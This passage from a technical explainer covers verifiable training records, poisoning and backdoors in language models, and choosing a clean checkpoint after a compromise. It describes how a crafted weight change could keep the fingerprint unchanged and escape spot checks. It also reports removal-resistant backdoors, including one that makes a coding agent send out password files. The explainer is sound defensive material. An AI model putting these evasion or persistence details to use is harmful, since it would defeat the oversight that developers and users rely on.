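In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a different design on language models with up to 2.02 billion parameters, about 4,000 times as many as SciCheck's largest. Their design repeats updates during training, on the trainer's own machines, to avoid storing a long series of checkpoints.

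A recording program runs beside the training software. For every update, it records:

- a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update
- a hash of the optimizer state before and after
- hashes of the training data used

The program then feeds the record into a random-number generator, which selects about 1% of updates for checking. The trainer can't know whether an update will be checked until after committing to its result. The program repeats each selected update from the earlier state and compares the results. It also signs each record and includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder records unnoticed.

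The outside verifier can work on an ordinary processor, without repeating any training. It reads the records and checks the signatures, the random choices and the results of the repeated updates. It also confirms that each update starts where the last one ended and that the final model matches its fingerprint.

The verifier has to trust a recording program on a computer that the trainer controls. The proofs assume a cryptographically secure link to the part of the program that signs the records. To run faster, the working version relies on disguised code that the trainer supposedly can't alter or imitate. Liu and Sharma gave an AI agent eight hours to forge a record, and it failed, but the system hasn't had a full professional security audit.

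Their soundness result limits the chance that a dishonest run passes. If k updates are wrong and the errors show up in the fingerprints or the optimizer state, the chance that all of them go undetected is at most 0.99^k. This limit is about 5% for 299 wrong updates, but a single wrong update goes undetected 99% of the time.

The guarantee is much weaker if an attacker designs a change to leave the fingerprint the same. To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much thinner matrix and hashes the result. If a row has 4,096 weights and the thin matrix has 41 columns, a change to that row must alter at least 42 weights to leave the fingerprint the same. When the program repeats an update, it also compares one randomly chosen weight. If the attacker changes only 42 weights in a model with 2.02 billion, the chance that this comparison picks one of them is about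 1 in 48 million, and the program repeats only 1% of updates.

For such changes, the experimental evidence is more encouraging than the proof. Liu and Sharma tried to change the behaviour of a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, and the fingerprint detected every altered model they report. But an attacker who needs only one bad update can ignore the fingerprint and accept a 1% chance that the update will be checked.

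In other tests, they added, removed or replaced training text throughout a run. With 1% of updates checked, the system detected these attacks almost every time once the amount of altered text reached levels that other studies have found effective for poisoning. The attacks were spread evenly over the run, so random checks had many chances to find them. On two GPUs, recording the largest model's training took up to 19% more time and 11% more memory.

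The data hashes also let a verifier check whether a particular passage was in the training data. If a team later discovers a poisoned document, it can search the records for that document's hash without having kept the dataset, although a slightly reworded copy wouldn't match.

### What a match establishes

Suppose a verifier repeats 59 random segments, all of them match, and the hashes link each segment to the next and the last one to the stored checkpoint. The verifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the segments are forged by more than the tolerance. Within those limits, the weights came from the committed data and code. Repeating segments on other machines can also expose hardware errors in the original run, if the errors are larger than the tolerance.

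The data may still be poisoned even when the recomputed weights match. If the committed dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, the trainer and the verifier both train on them and get the same weights. Xia and colleagues state that ReplayAudit cannot detect harmful data that the trainer has committed. SciCheck caught corrupted labels only because the scientist corrupted them after posting a description of the clean data. If the labels in the posted dataset had been wrong from the start, the verifier would have used the same wrong labels and found no error.

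The same applies to the code. If someone hid an instruction in the training program that alters the weights at step 40,000, the verifier's copy will make the same change. The verifier should therefore have someone review the code and then run it on an isolated machine.

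## After a compromise, which snapshot should be restored?

After a crash, engineers normally restore the newest complete snapshot because it loses the least work. After an attack, the newest snapshot may be the worst choice. If an intruder altered a model three weeks ago, every snapshot since then probably contains the alteration. SCOUT can choose a checkpoint automatically after a hardware fault, but after an attack people have to work out how far back to go:

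1. Estimate when the compromise began.
2. Find the newest snapshot from before that date.
3. Restore it on isolated machines and test it.
4. Compare the work it would lose with the risk that it still contains the fault, and go further back if the risk is too high.

An intruder may get in before doing any harm. Someone who broke in on March 1 might not alter the weights until March 20. A checkpoint from March 10 could then be sound, although the programs and keys saved that day are suspect. Unless the team can tell what the intruder did in between, it is safer to restore a snapshot from before March 1.

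A rough calculation can help with step 4. Suppose a 10-day-old snapshot has a 20% chance of being poisoned and a 40-day-old one has a 2% chance. Restoring the older one loses another 30 days of work but lowers the risk by 18 percentage points. It is the better choice if restoring a poisoned model would do more harm than losing about 167 days of work (30/0.18).

### How dwell time defeats retention

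Dwell time is the time between a compromise and its discovery. Suppose a team saves one copy a day, keeps each for 30 days, and discovers an intrusion after a dwell time of 45 days. The team made all 30 remaining copies after the intrusion began. The system deleted the last clean copy 15 days before the team discovered the intrusion.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports dwell times, or how long intruders went undetected, from the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median was 14 days overall, but 122 days for cyber espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Intruders using a program called BRICKSTORM went undetected for nearly 400 days in some cases. These figures cover many industries. A backdoor in a model could stay hidden longer than the intruder who planted it. A 122-day intrusion could have begun before a 54-day training run,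 and every checkpoint from that run would then have been saved after the intrusion began.

Kauldron, a library for training models, keeps only the three latest checkpoints by default. With a save every 9.3 minutes, the oldest would never be more than about 28 minutes old. Orbax's *Preservation Policy* describes ways to also keep older checkpoints at a chosen interval of steps or time.

Keeping a few old copies doesn't have to take much space. For a model with 405 billion parameters, the choices might be:

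| Schedule | Copies | Full checkpoints | Weights only | How far back it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily for 30 days | 30 | 170 TB | 24 TB | 30 days |
| Daily for 400 days | 400 | 2,268 TB | 324 TB | 400 days |
| 7 daily, 4 weekly and 15 monthly | 26 | 147 TB | 21 TB | At least 14 months |

The mixed schedule takes less space than 30 daily copies and would cover even the longest of Kutscher's cases. However, the team may have to go back further than necessary. With the 45-day-old intrusion, the newest clean copy could be about 76 days old, so the team would lose an extra month of work. The team could save more space by keeping only the weights of the oldest copies, but it couldn't properly resume training from those.

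The retention period also has to cover the time the investigation takes. If the team discovers an intrusion after 14 days, 16 of its 30 daily copies are still clean, but the system deletes one of them every day. The team should stop all automatic deletion at the first serious sign of an intrusion.

Teams need to keep logs for as long as they keep snapshots, because without the logs they may be unable to tell that a clean snapshot is clean. Kutscher warns that the usual 90 days of logs won't show how a long-term intruder got in. Ransomware groups also delete backups from cloud storage, so he recommends write-once storage and backup systems that don't depend on the company's main directory of user accounts.

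### Searching 64 snapshots

If the intruder altered stored files, checking their hashes against the signed manifests will show which files changed. If the fault entered during training, the hashes will match, and the team needs another way to find when it entered. Programmers have a similar problem when looking for the change that introduced a bug, and they solve it by bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range.

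Suppose snapshot 0 is clean, snapshot 64 is bad, and the fault entered somewhere in between. There are 64 possibilities for the first bad snapshot, and each test halves the number, so six tests are enough. If the fault first appears in snapshot 23, the search goes like this:

| Snapshot tested | Result | Where the first bad snapshot must be |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Bad | 1–32 |
| 16 | Clean | 17–32 |
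| 24 | Bad | 17–24 |
| 20 | Clean | 21–24 |
| 22 | Clean | 23–24 |
| 23 | Bad | 23 |

The team restores snapshot 22.

Now suppose the test misses the fault in snapshot 32. The team then searches snapshots 33–64 and tests 48, 40, 36, 34 and 33, which are all bad. Because nothing in the results looks wrong, the team concludes that the fault began in snapshot 33 and restores snapshot 32, which is poisoned.

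Three of the six tests in the correct search were on bad snapshots, and missing the fault in any of them would have led the team to a bad copy. If each test has an independent 5% chance of missing a fault, the chance of missing at least one of the three is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The AI auditor passed 41% of altered models in tests by Zeng and colleagues, and at that miss rate the chance would be about 80%.

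A false alarm does less damage. If the test wrongly flagged snapshot 16, the team would restore snapshot 15 and lose seven more snapshots' worth of work, but the restored copy would be clean.

The search always returns the newest snapshot that passed its test. If that snapshot is faulty, its test missed the fault, so it is the best one to test again. The team can also repeat every test. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes this as the simplest way to search with unreliable tests. The paper's own method, which updates the probability of each possible starting point after every test, did better than repetition in experiments with at least 1,000 positions.

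Repeating a test helps only if the errors are independent, which they aren't when the same scanner reads the same file again. But if the team knows the trigger and the backdoor responds to it in 20% of prompts, the chance that the backdoor responds to none of 20 separate prompts containing the trigger is 0.8^20, or about 1%.

The team can also start where the fault most likely began. *BISCEPTER* (Gao, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,172 bug reports for three large programs and found that half of the bugs came from the most recent 0.69% of changes. Its tool tested the most likely places first and needed about 26% fewer tests on average than ordinary bisection. Intrusions may not follow the same pattern, but a suspicious login would give the team a good place to start.

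### Faults that don't stay visible

Bisection is reliable only if every snapshot taken after a fault enters fails the test. A snapshot that contains a backdoor can pass. For example, a backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through pretraining data barely showed until after post-training.

If the team searched for the compromise by testing each checkpoint's behaviour, the pretraining checkpoints would pass. The team would then wrongly attribute the backdoor to post-training and choose to restore the last pretrained checkpoint. Repeating the clean post-training from that checkpoint would bring the backdoor back. To avoid this, the team could give a copy of each candidate the same short post-training before testing it.

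A backdoor's success rate can also rise and fall during fine-tuning on clean data, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. The team should therefore test several snapshots on each side of the point where the backdoor seems to start.

Comparing the weights of successive checkpoints doesn't depend on visible behaviour, but it gives only moderate evidence. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) reports tests on models with 1% to 50% of their training examples poisoned. A method that analyses the structure of the weight changes separated backdoored models from others moderately well. The size of the changes alone separated them much less well.

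### Tracing what came from the bad snapshot

Once the team has found the first bad snapshot, it has to find everything derived from that snapshot. This requires a lineage record, which shows what each model and dataset came from. The team lists everything made directly from the bad snapshot, then everything made from those items, and continues until it finds nothing new. For example, snapshot 23 might have led to a fine-tuned assistant, a quantised copy of the assistant, 100,000 training examples that the assistant wrote, and a new model trained on those examples.

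The draft guidance from Megas and colleagues recommends that organisations preserve part of this record as incident evidence, namely the training settings, training date and dataset version. It gives this recommendation its highest priority for securing AI systems.

| Made from the bad snapshot | How the fault can spread | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models and adapters | Clean fine-tuning may weaken a backdoor without removing it | Repeat the fine-tuning on a clean base |
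| Quantised copies | Rounding may leave the behaviour intact | Quantise the clean model |
| Distilled models | A student model learns from the bad model's answers | Distil again from a clean model |
| Synthetic data | The bad model's text may teach its behaviour to others | Remove the text from later datasets |
| Retrieval indexes | The bad model may have written summaries or computed the numbers used for searching | Rebuild the index from the original documents |

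Distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, doesn't pass on every backdoor. In the image classifiers in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026), backdoors with artificial triggers worked almost perfectly in the teachers but almost never in students distilled on clean data. The students did inherit a backdoor that the attacker had planted by changing only the labels of clean images that shared a natural feature. The teacher used the same internal parts for this backdoor as for ordinary images, so the student learned the backdoor along with the normal task.

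The team also has to check any models it got from other developers, because the fault may have come from one of them. Zhan and colleagues mention Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor made by further training an outside model, Kimi K2.5. There is no suggestion that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor. But if a company's base model had a backdoor when it arrived, all the company's snapshots of that model and its descendants would be suspect, however old.

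### Rolling back, repairing or retraining

Suppose poisoned data entered on day 40 of a 54-day run. The team has four main remedies:

| Remedy | What it costs | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to day 40 | The last 14 days of learning | The older model is good enough | The chosen snapshot is also bad |
| Roll back and replay clean data | About 14 days of computing | The team can identify the bad data | Some poisoned examples remain |
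| Repair the current model | Usually a short period of extra training | No clean snapshot exists, or the team needs time | The backdoor survives or changes |
| Retrain from the beginning | About 54 days of computing | The fault predates every usable snapshot | The data or code still contains the cause |

Rolling back a live service can also erase legitimate changes made after the snapshot. *AI Resilience Part 5*, an article by the backup software vendor HYCU, gives the example of an AI agent that wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity. The downgrade alters a forecast and moves staff to other work, while a salesperson adds notes to the same record. Restoring the old record would delete the notes and leave the forecast and staffing wrong. A team that restores an agent's memory or database therefore has to keep legitimate later changes and correct the error's effects in other systems.

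To replay clean data, the team first has to remove the poisoned examples. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a way to find them when nobody knows the trigger. Models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so the method selects the half of the dataset that the model predicts best. It retrains the model on that half and trains it to do worse on the rest. The resulting model is especially good at recognising poisoned examples, so the team can use it to filter the dataset before training a clean model.

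The filter has to remove most of the poisoned documents. If a dataset contains 500, removing half would leave 250, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor. Getting down to 100, which was too few in their experiments, would mean removing 80%, and other backdoors might need even fewer documents.

### Whether more training removes a backdoor

Repairing the compromised model is attractive because it keeps the model's current abilities. Ordinary training on clean data sometimes works. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), this training reduced a simple backdoor's success rate to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and to below 5% in one with 1 billion, but backdoors designed to last survived it.

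Zhan and colleagues tested larger models with a backdoor that made a coding agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. They fine-tuned each model on clean data for 3,000 updates, then used reinforcement learning on software tasks:

| Model (parameters) | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
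| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure is the share of 100 triggered tests in which the attack succeeded, so the small changes in the last column could be due to chance. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, success on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, and an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

They also trained a version of the backdoor to resist removal. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this backdoor succeeded in 74% of tests after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. The model solved 9% of a set of software tasks, the same as the model with the ordinary backdoor, so that score did not reveal the resistance to removal.

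If the team knows the trigger, it can target the backdoor directly. One method, gradient ascent, trains the model to stop giving the attacker's answer. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains how this can fail in a classifier. Making one answer less likely makes the others more likely, so the trigger may produce a different wrong answer. For example, a trigger that made a model label every news story "Sports" might make it choose "Business" instead. A test that checks only for the original wrong answer would miss this.

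Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. This reduced the shifting in their tests, but it requires a known or reconstructed trigger, and they don't guarantee that it removes the backdoor.

When a backdoor's trigger is unknown, researchers have tried planting a second backdoor and removing it, hoping the original disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 such experiments on agents with 8 billion parameters. Planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In 19 experiments, the original trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action instead. When they then removed the second backdoor, the original's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

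Models with several hidden backdoors were harder to clean. Planting another backdoor erased only about 36% of the hidden ones, although removing the new backdoor usually disabled the rest. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in the internal calculations of one repaired model that behaved normally.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the French one. Backdoors that made a model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", stayed at nearly full strength unless the researchers targeted them. Training only on clean data for the same 20 steps affected none of the backdoors, whereas Zhan and colleagues' 3,000 updates had a large effect.

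In all these studies, the researchers knew the original trigger and could check whether it still worked, which a team with an unknown backdoor can't do. Such a team should therefore treat repair as a temporary measure or a last resort, and prefer a clean snapshot or a retrained model for anything important.

### Making the restore safe

Even a clean snapshot won't stay clean if the intruder still has access. A safe order for the recovery is:

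1. Disconnect the affected systems and preserve the evidence, including the contents of memory where possible.
2. Close the entry point, whether it was a stolen account, a software flaw or a poisoned data source.
3. From a clean machine, cancel old passwords, access tokens and signing keys, and issue new ones.
4. Rebuild operating systems, libraries and training code from trusted sources.
5. Restore the chosen snapshot in isolation, test it, and then let users back in gradually.

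If the team changes passwords before closing the entry point, the intruder may steal the new ones. The team also shouldn't restore whole machines from old disk images without checking them, because an image may contain the intruder's programs alongside a sound model. It should check network equipment too, because according to Kutscher, BRICKSTORM runs in the memory of network devices and routinely survives restarts and standard clean-up.

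Megas and colleagues similarly advise organisations to deal with the root cause by removing poisoned training data, patching vulnerable AI libraries and fully revoking the attacker's access.

The team should keep the compromised snapshot, with its logs, code and dataset version, in separate storage that the restore program can't use. The team can later use that snapshot to check whether a new backdoor test would have caught the attack. It should also keep the clean snapshots on either side of the suspected date until the investigation ends, because new evidence may move that date.
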